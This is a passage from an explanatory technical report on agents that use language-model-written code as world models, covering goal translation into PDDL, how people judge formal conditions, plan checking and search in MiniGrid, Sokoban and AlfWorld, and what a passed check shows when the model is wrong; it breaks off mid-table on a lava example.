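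Ahmed and colleagues report that these functions were brittle. In BabyAI, they first represented doors with names such as "open_door" and "closed_door". The language model then wrote predicates with false assumptions, for instance that an open door would disappear from the state. A predicate that checked for the door's absence would return false even when the door was open. When the researchers instead represented each door as an object with true-or-false fields for "closed" and "locked", the language model consistently wrote correct predicates.

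The example predicate in their prompt, which tests whether one object is to the left of another, shows another way such functions can go wrong. It returns false if either object is missing from the state, so a misspelt name makes it return false every time without raising an error. A rule such as "the ball must never be to the left of the box" would then count as satisfied wherever the ball was.

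TheoryCoder-2 keeps its abstractions and reuses them in later levels. In three of the five levels of MiniHack, another set of grid games, it needed no further output from the language model. This saves a lot of computation, but an undetected mistake in a predicate can carry over to every level that uses that predicate.

Invented predicates can define new words, such as "near the door", from what the state contains, but they can't add information that the state lacks.

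### How often language models translate goals correctly

Researchers have measured how well language models turn English into formal goals, mostly in PDDL. The simplest measures are whether a computer can read the output and whether a planner can find a plan for it. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) added a check of whether the output describes the same problem as a correct reference.

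This is hard to test because many different goals can be equivalent. In a world of three blocks, "A is on B and B is on C" implies that C is on the table and that nothing is on A. A goal that lists those extra facts is longer but means the same. The *Planetarium* algorithm works in three steps:

1. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the agent reaches that goal from the given start.
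2. It turns each problem into a graph that links objects to the facts about them.
3. It tests whether the two graphs match once the objects of one have been renamed.

An instruction such as "make a tower of height 3" does not specify which blocks to use, so the algorithm accepts any suitable choice.

When GPT-4o wrote problems with no training examples, a computer could read 96.1% of them and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. Nearly three quarters of the solvable problems were the wrong problem. WorldCoder's optimism constraint roughly tests solvability, so this result gives a sense of how much that test can miss.

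However, these figures also count as failures any mistakes in the starting state, which GPT-4o had to write out along with the goal condition. The model dates from 2024, and some of the problems contained more than 80 facts.

Newer models do much better when they have to write only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 the PDDL rules of a world, a list of its objects and a goal in everyday English. The goals came from employees of their company, which uses planning to test video games. More than half were written by people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the rules. The models translated 92% to 96% of the 90 goals correctly.

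Half of the goals in this test were impossible to express, for example because the rules had no predicate for what the person wanted. The right answer to these 45 requests was to say so, but each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of them.

The published percentages and error counts imply 33 errors across all six models. In 18 of them, a model wrote a goal for a request that the rules couldn't express, and in nine, a model refused a request that the rules could express. One of the remaining six was a syntax error, so only about five of the 270 attempts at expressible goals produced a syntactically valid goal with the wrong meaning.

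In this test, then, the models were good at translating goals when the necessary vocabulary existed, and their most common mistake was to translate a goal even though the vocabulary for it was missing. This mistake is serious for a planning agent because the planner may well find a plan that meets the condition, and nothing in the result shows that the condition leaves out part of the request.

An earlier version of Balyo and colleagues' prompt led to many more such errors. They reduced the number by describing in the prompt why a goal might be impossible to express. They also told the models to use as few predicates as necessary, which gave more correct goals in their tests. However, this advice could lead a model to leave out a requirement, since that also makes the goal shorter.

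Checking equivalence is still difficult outside a few well-studied worlds. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses a test like *Planetarium*'s for the three worlds that support it and compares only the structure of the files in three others. The benchmark in *PDDLCoder* (2026) runs the resulting plans in a simulated environment, because an English description allows several valid encodings. The paper makes no claim about equivalence.

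Running the plans is closer to what users care about, but it is a weaker test of the goal condition, because a lax condition such as "carries something green" causes no failure in a room where the only green object is the box.

All these benchmarks compare the model's output with a reference goal or a reference environment. An agent given a new instruction has neither, so the person who gave the instruction has to judge whether the condition matches what they meant.

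### How well people judge formal conditions

People often find it hard to judge formal conditions by reading them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants read sets of rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that also handles numerical quantities and time limits. They had to decide whether the rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

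Participants tended to accept the rules they saw. This made them more accurate when the rules were valid and less accurate when they weren't. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education also made a significant difference.

A one-line test for a green box is much easier to read than a set of temporal rules, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to it. The tendency to accept what is on the page is more likely to apply. Code often comes with a comment or function name saying what it should do, and a reader who is inclined to agree may check that description instead of the code. WorldCoder's first draft for the green box is easy to misread in this way because its comment is accurate but its colour test is incomplete.

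People also misunderstand temporal rules outside this experiment. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studies people's misconceptions about linear temporal logic. The earlier table gives two meanings of "before", and a reader could approve a formula that expresses one when they had the other in mind.

Some human goals may not be expressible as programs. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) proposes that a certain class of them can be represented as programs that take a person's behaviour and return a signal of progress. The paper stresses that these programs have to capture how goals extend over time, which a condition on the final state can't do.

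The same paper accepts that some goals are hard to turn into a program and suggests using a probability distribution over several programs instead. For a vague instruction, this seems more honest than choosing one reading and hiding the choice in the code. It also helps identify states worth asking the person about, namely those for which two candidate conditions give different answers.

### Testing the green-box condition

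Asking people to judge particular situations avoids asking them to read formulas. For "pick up the green box", the person can decide, before seeing any code, which states should count as success. A computer then evaluates the condition on each state and compares the answers. The table does this for the correct condition and three faulty ones:

| State | Should it pass? | Holds a green box | Holds something green | Holds a box | Holds a green box and faces right |
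|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the green box, facing right | Yes | True | True | True | True |
| Holding the green box, facing up | Yes | True | True | True | False |
| Holding a green key, facing right | No | False | True | False | False |
| Holding a red box, facing right | No | False | False | True | False |
| Empty hands, green box in the next cell | No | False | False | False | False |

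Each faulty condition gives a wrong answer in exactly one row, even though all of them can satisfy the optimism constraint.

The states in the table come from taking a state that should pass and changing one variable at a time. If changing the agent's direction or position makes the condition false, the condition is too strict. If changing the type or colour of the object the agent is holding leaves the condition true, it is too lax.

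For this goal, one can even test every case that matters. A MiniGrid agent can carry a key, a ball or a box, each in six colours, or nothing, which makes 19 possibilities. The condition should be true in exactly one of them. "Holds something green" is true in three, and "holds a box" is true in six. Few goals are this simple, because each variable the condition uses multiplies the number of combinations.

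The person will hesitate over some states, such as one in which the agent has picked up the box and dropped it again, because the instruction doesn't specify whether such states meet the goal. It is better to notice this ambiguity while choosing test states than after the agent has acted.

A language model can also write the tests. In Hu and colleagues' system, one agent writes tests for the predicates, actions and fixed rules of a new world model, and another tries to carry out tasks in it and looks for failures such as unreachable goals. With GPT-4.1-mini, 93.1% of the system's PDDL models passed a validity check. The conditions for each action scored only 63.7 out of 100 for similarity to the reference versions, although this score may penalise some correct conditions that are written differently.

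The same language model is used for every role in that system, so if it interprets "green box" as anything green, it may write the faulty condition and then a test that the condition passes. The expected answers are therefore most useful when they come from the person who gave the instruction, or at least from someone who hasn't seen the code.

### Showing a person the shortest plan

Test states can expose only mistakes that someone thought of. A planner can find others, because it searches for any way to make the condition true. The shortest plan that satisfies the condition is especially useful, since it leaves out every action the condition doesn't require.

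Take a small Unlock Pickup level in which the key, the door and the box are all green. With the walls and empty cells left out, the starting state is:

```
Agent(1, 2, direction=(1, 0), carrying=None)
Key(1, 3, color=green)
Door(2, 2, color=green, state=locked)
Box(3, 2, color=green)
```

Under correct MiniGrid rules, the shortest plan for "holds a green box" takes nine actions. The agent turns right, picks up the key, turns left and opens the door. It then turns right, drops the key, turns left, moves into the doorway and picks up the box. For "holds something green", the shortest plan is "turn right, pick up", which leaves the agent holding the green key. A person watching these two moves on a screen can see the mistake without reading any code.

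Whether this method reveals a wrong condition depends on the level. If the key and the door were red, both conditions would lead to the same nine actions, and the plan would look sensible. The starting state should therefore include objects that nearly match the target, such as a green key or a red box, closer to the agent than the target itself.

The shortest plan is less useful for finding conditions that are too strict. In the level above, the agent happens to face right when it picks up the box, so "holds a green box and faces right" produces the same nine actions. The second row of the table of test states exposes the fault because the agent there holds the box while facing up.

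A plan can also show the person something they hadn't thought to mention. The nine-action plan leaves the door open, and the condition allows this because it has no clause about the door. If the person wants the door closed afterwards, they can say so before the agent moves, and the condition will need such a clause.

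## How is a plan checked against the goal condition before acting?

An agent needs a plan that satisfies its goal condition. Testing a given plan takes a few lines of code, but finding one that passes can take a long search, and a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. It helps to separate testing from searching, because testing a single plan can give a clear answer even when the search doesn't.

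### Testing one plan

The following function tests a plan inside the program world model:

```
def check_plan(start, plan, transition, goal):
    state, trace = deepcopy(start), []
    for action in plan:
        try:
            after = transition(deepcopy(state), action)
            if after is None:
                raise ValueError("no next state")
            reached = goal(state, action, after)
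        except Exception as error:
            return "error", trace, (action, error)
        trace.append((state, action, after))
        if reached:
            return "pass", trace, None
        state = after
    return "fail", trace, None
```

The checker copies the current state, applies the actions one at a time and tests the goal condition after each. It returns a verdict and a *trace*, which lists each action with the states before and after it. In the first green-box example, the plan "move forward, pick up" passes. "Move forward" alone fails, and the trace shows the agent next to the box with empty hands.

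The copying is necessary because some transition functions change the state they receive. The printed MiniGrid program does this, and the Sokoban program that Tang and colleagues print makes no copy at all. Suppose a planner tries "turn right" and then goes back to try "move forward" from the same state. Without a full copy, the agent in that state has already turned, so the program moves it in the wrong direction.

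Without copies, the Sokoban rewards would also be wrong, because the reward function compares the boxes before and after a move. If both states are the same list, pushing the first of two boxes onto a target returns −0.1 instead of 0.9. The code that calls these functions presumably makes the copies itself.

`check_plan` stops at the first success because a WorldCoder episode ends there. The agent must then stop at the same action and drop the rest of the plan. *OPINE-World* instead passes a plan if the program predicts a positive reward at any step, even if that step is not the last. A plan that puts a hot egg in the fridge and takes it out again could therefore pass, so the agent has to know which step earned the reward.

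The function checks a trajectory condition against the whole trace. It can reject a plan as soon as the plan breaks a "never" rule, but it can't confirm that the plan obeys the rule until the last action.

### Searching for a plan that passes

*Breadth-first search* tries every one-action plan, then every two-action plan, and so on, so the first plan that meets the goal condition is a shortest one. To save work, it remembers the states it has reached and doesn't continue from them again.

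This greatly reduces the search in the small Unlock Pickup level with the green key, door and box, where the shortest plan has nine actions. MiniGrid has seven actions, so there are 7⁹, or about 40 million, sequences of that length. If each of the two rooms has three cells, there are at most 4,116 states: 7 positions and 4 directions for the agent, 7 places each for the key and the box (including the agent's hands), and 3 conditions of the door.

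The search has to detect when two states are the same. In the printed MiniGrid program, picking up the key and putting it back moves it to the end of the list of objects. Comparing the lists would make this look like a new state, so the search should compare sets.

With a trajectory condition, the search can make the opposite mistake. Two routes may lead to the same position when only one of them opened the door before taking the box. If the search reaches the position by the wrong route first, it may discard the right one as a repeat. The memory variables described earlier prevent this by making the two states different.

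Tang and colleagues say that they used *depth-limited value iteration* in their simpler environments. *CASSANDRA* describes WorldCoder's usual planner as breadth-first search. Value iteration gives each state a number, which is the best total reward the agent can get from there in at most k actions:

```
V₀(s) = 0
Vₖ(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of
          r                       if the action reaches the goal
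          r + γ × Vₖ₋₁(T(s, a))   otherwise
```

Here r is the predicted reward, and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the green-box example, the agent can't succeed with a single action, so V₁ is 0 at the start. It can succeed with two, by moving forward and then taking the box, so with a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.9, V₂ is 0.9.

If the program gives a positive reward for success and 0 otherwise, Vₖ is positive exactly when some plan of at most k actions passes. WorldCoder's first draft for the green box gave 1 for each step towards the box, so the value could be positive even if no plan passed. The planner therefore still has to test the done flag.

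AlfWorld needs longer plans, so Tang and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search* there. It builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends more time on the branches that look promising. To decide where to go next, it compares the possible next steps by this quantity:

```
average score + c × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to this step)
```

The first term favours steps that have scored well, the second favours steps the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The search adds a new action at the end of the chosen branch, scores the result and updates the averages along the branch. The standard method computes this score by simulating further actions to see what reward follows. Tang and colleagues replaced this simulation with the text-overlap score mentioned earlier, because nearly every partial plan in AlfWorld receives no reward.

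The scoring formula gives less credit for each repetition of a word. In a plan of average length, ten mentions of "alarmclock" count only about 2.2 times as much as one. When every repetition counted equally, the planner favoured long plans that kept picking up the alarm clock and going to the desk, and it could use up its whole budget on them. A search can therefore miss an easy plan because of how it ranks its options, even if the program and the goal condition are correct.

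What an empty search shows depends on how the search works:

| Search | If it finds no passing plan and meets no errors |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first, until no new states remain | No plan passes in this program from this start |
| Breadth-first or value iteration, up to k actions | No plan of at most k actions passes |
| Monte Carlo tree search, within a budget | Perhaps the search needed more time |

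The result in the first row amounts to a proof, but only about the program. Monte Carlo tree search rarely produces such a proof. In Tang and colleagues' pseudocode, the search does not merge repeated states, so its tree is endless if the agent can walk back and forth between two rooms. *CASSANDRA*'s planner for a theme-park game considers only a sample of the possible actions at each point, so it can miss an action by chance.

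An agent may also act when its search has found no plan that passes the goal check. When the search budget runs out, Tang and colleagues' pseudocode returns the first action of the branch with the best average score.

### When the program crashes

In the last version of the MiniGrid program that Tang and colleagues print, the routine for the "toggle" action looks for a door in front of the agent and then makes this comparison:

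```
doors_in_next_position[0].color == agent.carrying.color
```

If the agent faces a door with empty hands, Python raises an error because `agent.carrying` is `None`, which has no colour. If there is no door ahead, Python skips the comparison and raises no error. This result and the AlfWorld results below come from reading the printed listings, not from running them.

In the small Unlock Pickup level, the agent starts with empty hands, facing the door, so a breadth-first search would hit the error while trying one-action plans. If the error stopped the whole search, the planner would never find the nine-action plan, even though every step of that plan works in the same program.

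The data-fit constraint can expose this error only if the agent has tried to open a door with empty hands. The agent presumably hadn't, since the program is supposed to reproduce every record. The agent succeeded with this program, so the surrounding code probably catches such errors, although the published pseudocode has no step for them.

When the program crashes, it has made no prediction, so treating the crash as an action that does nothing is a guess. The guess would be right for the door, since a locked door in MiniGrid stays shut if the agent has no key, but it would be wrong for other actions.

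It is safer to give up only the branch that crashed, record the error and continue the search. If another plan passes, the error doesn't affect the check, because the program ran every step of that plan. If no plan passes, the result should be "unknown" rather than "no plan exists", because a working plan might begin with the action that crashed. A program can also run forever without raising an error, so each call needs a time limit, and exceeding it should count as a crash.

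The record should also show whether the transition function or the goal condition failed. WorldCoder's first draft for the green box crashed inside the goal condition when the agent took the box. A planner that silently discarded that branch would have lost the only correct way to finish.

### Four explanations for an empty search

A search may find no plan because it stopped too early, because the goal condition is too strict, because the program is wrong, or because the task is impossible. The search result looks the same in all four cases, but a person can often tell them apart with a hand-written plan and a few test states.

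| Explanation | How to test it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The search stopped too early | See why it stopped, and run `check_plan` on a hand-written plan | It reached a limit, or the hand-written plan passes |
| The condition is too strict | Apply it to a transition that should count as success | It returns false or crashes |
| The program is wrong | Read the trace of the hand-written plan | A step crashes or has the wrong effect |
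| No plan exists | Search until no new states remain, and compare the rules with observations | Nothing passes, and the rules that block the agent are correct |

Suppose the egg in the hot-egg example starts cold on a counter. A sensible plan is to go to the egg, pick it up, go to the microwave, heat the egg, go to the fridge, open it and put the egg in. The printed goal condition accepts this plan because the final "put" action leaves a hot egg in the fridge.

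`check_plan` returns "error" at the fourth action. The function that the program uses for "heat" is an empty placeholder, so it returns `None` instead of a state. The fault is therefore in the transition function. The printed reward function would also crash on this value, because it searches the state for the agent. Without the hand-written plan, a search that treated errors as dead ends could report that no plan exists, although heating an egg is possible in AlfWorld.

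The same listing contains a complete but unused function for heating things in a microwave. Calling it would remove the error, but the plan would still fail. When the agent picks up the egg, the program sets the egg's location to `None`. Its rule for "put" then requires the egg's location to match the agent's, so the egg stays in the agent's hand. The program raises no error this time, and only the trace shows what went wrong.

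The agent solved heating tasks in the experiments, so it probably used a different version of the program from the one printed. Tang and colleagues don't say whether the printed transition function and the hot-egg reward function come from the same run. Still, the listings show how a program can make a feasible goal look impossible.

WorldCoder treats every empty search as a sign that the code is faulty, without distinguishing the four explanations. This is often a good guess early in learning, when the program lacks many rules.

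It would be a bad guess for the very hard Sokoban levels, where Tang and colleagues suggest keeping the same program and using a stronger planner. If the agent had kept learning on those levels, the repair prompt could have led the language model to change a correct program. Their proof that the agent reaches its goal within a bounded number of actions assumes an optimal planner, so this problem does not arise there.

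In *OPINE-World*, an agent without a passing plan can run an experiment instead. It looks for object-action combinations that it has rarely tried or that have had different effects at different times, and it chooses actions that might explain them. This can reveal a rule missing from the current program, which searching that program would not find. However, the language model also writes and revises the planner, so a search may find no plan because of a bug in the search code.

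### Preconditions that give a reason

In the printed MiniGrid program, a forbidden action usually leaves the state unchanged, and the program doesn't record why. The AlfWorld program sometimes prints a message, for example that the agent must hold an object to cool it, but doesn't return the message to the planner.

*CASSANDRA* makes such reasons part of the program. Its language model writes separate functions for the effects of each action, for changes that happen regardless of the action (such as paying salaries), and for each action's preconditions, as in STRIPS. Each precondition function tests one requirement. It returns true or false together with a sentence explaining any failure. In the same format, a precondition for opening a locked door could be:

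```
def carries_a_key(state, action):
    if isinstance(agent(state).carrying, Key):
        return True, "Precondition does not fail"
    return False, "the agent is not carrying a key"
```

The program applies an action's effects only if all its preconditions hold. If it ran this function first, it would give an agent with empty hands a reason instead of crashing. The function would also correct a second mistake in the printed door routine, which compares colours without testing whether the object is a key, so a green ball opens a green door.

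When a search finds no plan, the reasons given for failed actions help explain why. If every attempt to get through the door ends with "the agent is not carrying a key", a person can check whether the level contains one. If the reason is a rule that the real environment doesn't have, the program is wrong.

*CASSANDRA* distinguishes four errors when it compares a prediction with an observation: the code crashed, a precondition was too strict, the preconditions were too lax, or the predicted state was wrong. A precondition that is too strict makes the agent reject plans that would work, while preconditions that are too lax let it accept plans that will fail. Telling these errors apart requires a record of whether each action was valid in the environment, which WorldCoder doesn't record separately.

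The researchers trained the system on 300 transitions, half of them from failed actions, and found that the failures helped it learn good preconditions. In the theme-park game, it correctly predicted whether an action would work 85.9% of the time before revising its code and 94.5% afterward. A version of WorldCoder that the researchers adapted to learn from the same kind of data reached 90.5%. Because the system's predictions are sometimes wrong, the reason it gives for a failure can be wrong too, and remains a claim about the program's rules until someone tests it in the environment.

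### Why checking in code is cheap

A complete search of the small Unlock Pickup level needs at most 4,116 × 7 = 28,812 calls to the transition function. Ordinary code can do this quickly. If a language model predicted each next state instead, at one second per prediction, the same search would take up to about eight hours.

WorldCoder queries the language model mainly while writing the program. In Sokoban this took about 400,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), which cost about $15 in 2024. The agent could then plan and act any number of times without another query. ReAct queries the language model before every move, so its cost grows with each action.

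*CASSANDRA* gives a more direct comparison with WALL-E, an agent that uses a language model to predict the next state. In the theme-park game, WALL-E's predictions took about 21 times as long as *CASSANDRA*'s, even though *CASSANDRA* also runs neural networks to predict random events such as how many guests arrive. The ratio is more useful than the absolute times because the paper gives the planning time limit as an hour per action in one place and an hour per game in another.

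The difference in speed affected how much each planner could search. For each decision, *CASSANDRA*'s planner ran 90 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and looked three actions ahead. With WALL-E, the researchers had to cut this to two rounds and two actions, even after doubling the time allowed, and the experiments still cost more than $100. WALL-E's poorer results in the game may therefore be partly due to the shorter search, not only to its less accurate predictions.

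## If the model is wrong, what does a passed check still show?

A passed check carries over to the real environment if the program is right wherever the plan depends on it. This condition is much weaker than being right everywhere, but it is still hard to confirm, because the agent learned the program from a modest number of observations and the planner picked the plan by searching that same program.

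### Which predictions have to be right

A plan with n actions uses n transitions. In the small Unlock Pickup level with the green key, door and box, the nine-action plan for "holds a green box" depends on only nine of the 28,812 state-action pairs.

The goal condition must be false on the first eight of the same nine transitions, or the agent would stop too early, and true on the last.

A search that finds no passing plan depends on many more predictions than a passed check does. Its result covers every possible sequence of actions, so a single wrong prediction anywhere could make the search miss a plan that works.

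If the world is deterministic, the program reproduces all of the agent's records, and the agent has already taken each of the plan's actions in exactly the same state, then the plan is certain to turn out as the program predicts. But most plans contain at least one new step, and a passed check then depends on a rule that the language model generalised from other cases or guessed.

### Success or a counterexample

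Tang and colleagues don't claim that a passed check is right. They prove a bound on how long the agent can go on being wrong. If its program always satisfies the data-fit and optimism constraints, the agent reaches its goal after at most this many actions:

```
D × (K + 1)
```

D is the *diameter* of the real environment. For every pair of states there is a shortest route from one to the other, and D is the length of the longest of these routes.

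K limits how many surprises the agent can meet. A set of observations is *mutually independent* if none of them follows from the rest, meaning that for each one, the agent could write a program that explains all the others but not that one. K is the size of the largest such set. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether boxes block its way, whether it can carry two things, or whether a locked door needs a key, and each observation settles one of these questions. K is then 3, although there are eight possible programs.

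The proof has four steps:

1. The program satisfies the optimism constraint, so the planner finds a plan that passes.
2. The agent carries out the plan. If every prediction is right, the agent reaches the goal. If not, it observes a transition or reward that the program predicted wrongly, which is a counterexample.
3. The counterexample is new information. The program explained all the earlier records but not this one, so the earlier records didn't imply it.
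4. The agent can therefore meet at most K counterexamples, each after at most D actions, and the next attempt must succeed.

With D = 20 and K = 9, the failed attempts take at most 180 actions and the successful one takes 20, for a total of at most 200. Tang and colleagues note that random exploration needs exponentially many actions in the worst case to find one counterexample.

The second step is the core of the argument. For any D and K, an agent that acts on a passed check either succeeds or finds a counterexample. In the printed Unlock Pickup run, the agent finds four counterexamples before it succeeds.

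An agent that can try again therefore loses only a limited number of actions to wrong passes. The theorem is much less useful for predicting whether the next plan will work. With K = 9, nine out of ten passes could be wrong, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that any particular pass is wrong.

The definitions of D and K also need care. The planner finds the shortest plan in the program, which may be longer than the shortest route in the world. If the program treats an open passage as a wall, the agent can take a 50-step detour in a world where D is 20. The argument still works if we replace D with the length of the longest plan the planner returns.

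K, as the paper defines it, seems too small. Suppose one of ten numbered buttons opens a door, and pressing a wrong button reveals whether the right number is higher or lower. An agent that tries 1, then 2, then 3 can be wrong nine times before it gets to 10. But "higher than 3" implies "higher than 2", so each new record makes the previous one redundant, and no mutually independent set in this world has more than two members. With D = 20 and K = 2, the formula allows 60 actions, but ten attempts could take up to 200 if the buttons are far apart.

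The proof is incomplete because it adds each counterexample to the independent set without showing that the older members remain independent. A safer K is the length of the longest possible series of surprises, which is 9 for the buttons. If the agent chooses from finitely many programs, this length is always less than the number of programs, because each counterexample rules out at least one program and never the true one.

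### When the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem assumes a deterministic world. In a world with chance events, a plan can fail even if the agent understands the rules. The agent may also record two different outcomes for the same action in the same state, and then no deterministic program can satisfy the data-fit constraint.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of WorldCoder in Crafter-OO, a survival game with monsters that move at random. The program had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. It never ranked the true state first, while a model that guessed at random did so 8.5% of the time.

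The theorem also assumes that the true rules are among the programs the agent could write. This is plausible for Python programs if the state contains every variable that matters. In practice, the language model also has to find the right program.

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model (7 billion parameters) the written rules of invented worlds and asked it to write the corresponding programs. With four interacting rules, the programs predicted every test case correctly. With eight rules they got 53% right, and with sixteen only 15%. These results suggest that there is a limit to how many interacting rules a model can handle, though the limit is probably much higher for current models.

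The planner must also be optimal, because a planner with a limited budget can miss the passing plan that the first step of the proof relies on.

Finally, D is finite only if the agent can get from every state to every other, which fails wherever an action can't be undone. Strictly, this condition fails even in Unlock Pickup, because the agent can't lock the door again once it is open. The failure is harmless there, since no later attempt needs a locked door.

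An error in the model can do real damage in Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there for good. Suppose the program wrongly allowed pulling. A plan that pushed a box into a corner to get past it could then pass the check, because the program would treat the push as reversible. The game would match the program's predictions until the player tried to pull the box out. The agent would then have a counterexample to its model, but it would already have lost the level.

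Losing a level does little harm to a WorldCoder agent, because the next episode starts afresh. Outside a game, there may be no next episode. The agent still either succeeds or gets a counterexample, but the damage may already be done by the time it gets one.

### Is a reachable goal evidence about the world?

A plan that reaches the goal in WorldCoder's program is only weak evidence that the goal is possible. Under the optimism constraint, the language model keeps revising the program until some plan passes, so a pass is almost as likely when the goal is impossible as when it is possible. A pass would be a reasonable basis for concluding that the goal is possible if nobody had considered the goal while writing the program.

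Suppose a task has a 50% chance of being possible before any check. If a program written without regard to the goal has a passing plan for 90% of possible tasks and 10% of impossible ones, a pass raises that chance to 90%. If the language model instead revises the program until a plan passes, whether or not the task is possible, a pass leaves the chance at 50%.

In the printed Unlock Pickup run, the language model wrote its first rules for moving, picking up, dropping and toggling before any of these actions had visibly worked. Tang and colleagues label these additions as imagined "without interactions". At those moments, a passed check showed only that the language model could think of a way to reach the goal.

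A pass in such a program shows that the agent's records don't rule out the goal. This means very little after ten records of turning on the spot, but more after thousands of varied records, because an invented route has to be consistent with all of them. A pass is also not quite automatic, since the language model can run out of requests before it writes a program that passes.

A passed check is also better evidence if the transition function hasn't changed since the instruction arrived, because the language model didn't write those rules to make this goal reachable. A plan for "open the door" in the third MiniGrid environment could pass this way. An agent could easily log whether the function has changed.

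### What a held-out test can show

A more direct way to assess a program is to test it on transitions that played no part in writing it. Suppose the program is wrong on a fraction ε of transitions, and a tester draws N of them independently. The chance that the program gets all N right is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). If ε were larger than ln(1/δ)/N, this chance would be below δ. So after a test with no errors, the tester can say with confidence 1 − δ that

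```
ε ≤ ln(1/δ) / N
```

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the limit is about 3/N. A plan fails only if at least one of its steps goes wrong, so the chance that a 20-step plan fails is at most 20 times the error rate. This holds even if errors tend to occur together.

| Test transitions, all predicted correctly | Error rate is at most | A 20-step plan fails at most |
|---|---|---|
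| 100 | 3% | 60% of the time |
| 300 | 1% | 20% of the time |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% of the time |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1% of the time |

The test in the last row takes at least 60 times as many transitions as WorldCoder needed to learn Unlock Pickup.

The agent's own records can't be used to test the program because the language model revises the program until it fits all of them. If the language model repairs the program using an error found in a test, the new version needs new test data.

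Choosing between programs weakens the result as well. If the tester picks whichever of 50 finished programs passes the test, the limit becomes ln(50/δ)/N. With 300 transitions, this raises the limit from 1% to 2.3%.

The figures in the last column also depend on the plan's steps resembling the test data, as they would if they were drawn at random from the same source.

### Why a planner finds the errors

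A planner searches for steps that make the goal condition true rather than choosing them at random, and an error in the program can make the condition true just as well as a real opportunity can.

A program for the small Unlock Pickup level could be correct except that it lets the agent walk through a door that isn't open. The fault matters only when the agent stands next to the closed or locked door, faces it and moves forward. That is at most 196 of the 28,812 combinations of state and action, or about 0.7%. But the shortest plan in this program has two actions instead of nine, "move forward, pick up", and the first uses the fault.

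If a tester drew 300 of these combinations at random, the program would pass the test about 13% of the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that the error rate is at most 1%. The tester would also conclude that a two-step plan fails at most 2% of the time, but the planner's two-step plan fails every time.

Breadth-first search makes this worse because it finds short plans first, and these include plans that rely on false shortcuts. But the problem would remain with any other search order. Suppose a planner tests 1,000 candidate plans, of which two really work. If the program wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about ten bad plans pass along with the two good ones. About five out of six plans that pass are then bad, even though the check is right about 99% of the candidates.

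*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how world models fail, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use. Errors can build up over an imagined sequence of states, and optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

In reinforcement learning theory, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's *simulation lemma* (2002) relates a model's errors to errors in its evaluation of a plan. In a common form, if the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε for every state and action, its estimate of the chance that an H-step plan succeeds is off by at most H × ε.

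For a deterministic program in a deterministic world, the error on a transition is either 0 or 1, so "at most ε everywhere" would require a perfect program. A finer version of the lemma counts only the errors on transitions that occur when the plan is run in the real environment. A tester needs this count, but data from random exploration may be of little use for estimating it.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell studied this mismatch in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). A model can fit its exploration data well and still lead to poor decisions, because the plan may lead to states that the exploration rarely reached. In their method, the agent repeatedly plans with its current model, acts on the plan, adds the resulting transitions to the exploration data and refits the model. They prove that this leads to good decisions if some model fits the combined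 data well and the exploration covers the states that a good plan would visit. Unlike WorldCoder's theorem, theirs doesn't require the true rules to be among the available models.

WorldCoder also learns from the results of its own plans, so it tends to correct the errors that its planner has exploited. But this takes repeated attempts, because after each repair the planner may exploit a different error in a part of the program that the agent has never tested.

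Several of Schwoebel and colleagues' experiments show that testing a model on familiar data can be misleading. They used a simulated software project called "sprint", in which shipping features quickly builds up technical debt, which later causes bugs. One simple model stored 10,000 transitions from random play and predicted by looking up the most similar one. It reproduced all eight test runs of a familiar kind without error, but correctly answered only 30% of the questions designed to exercise every rule.

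Programs written from observations had a similar weakness. A language model with 30 billion parameters, given recorded transitions instead of written rules, wrote programs that reproduced about 90% of those transitions but answered only 33% of the questions correctly.

Schwoebel and colleagues attribute such failures more to the data than to the language model. In another experiment, an agent had to identify the true set of rules among 108 candidates. In two cases out of five, random actions never identified it, because the rules differed only when the debt was high and random actions rarely raised it that far. A planner that ships features as fast as it can would quickly reach that level of debt.

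One way around the problem is to test whole plans instead of single transitions. If the planner's plans succeed in all 300 of 300 randomly chosen levels, the failure rate on further levels of the same kind is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. With 20-step plans, this takes 6,000 actions, the same number as in the table above. The plans no longer have to resemble random test data, because the test uses the planner's own plans. The result still applies only to that program, that planner and that kind of level and goal.

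### When the program treats lava as a wall

Some MiniGrid levels contain lava. An agent can move onto it, but the episode then ends with no reward. The five environments in WorldCoder's curriculum have no lava, so the agent never saw any. Even so, the function for moving forward in its final program lists lava with walls, boxes, balls, keys and unopened doors as things that block the agent.

The language model presumably guessed this rule. The agent's records don't contradict it, and no amount of test data from the same five environments would.

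To see which checks this error affects, imagine a room with lava between the agent and the goal square, and an empty row of cells below:

```
Agent(1, 2, direction=(1, 0), carrying=None)
Lava(2, 2)
Goal(3, 2)
```

The next table compares the final program, the correct rules, and a program that treats lava as ordinary floor, as WorldCoder's early version would have. The last column applies the trajectory condition "never stand on lava" to the single action "move forward", which in the game takes the agent into the lava.

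| Lava in the program | Shortest plan to the goal square | What that plan does in the game | "Never stand on lava" for "move forward" |
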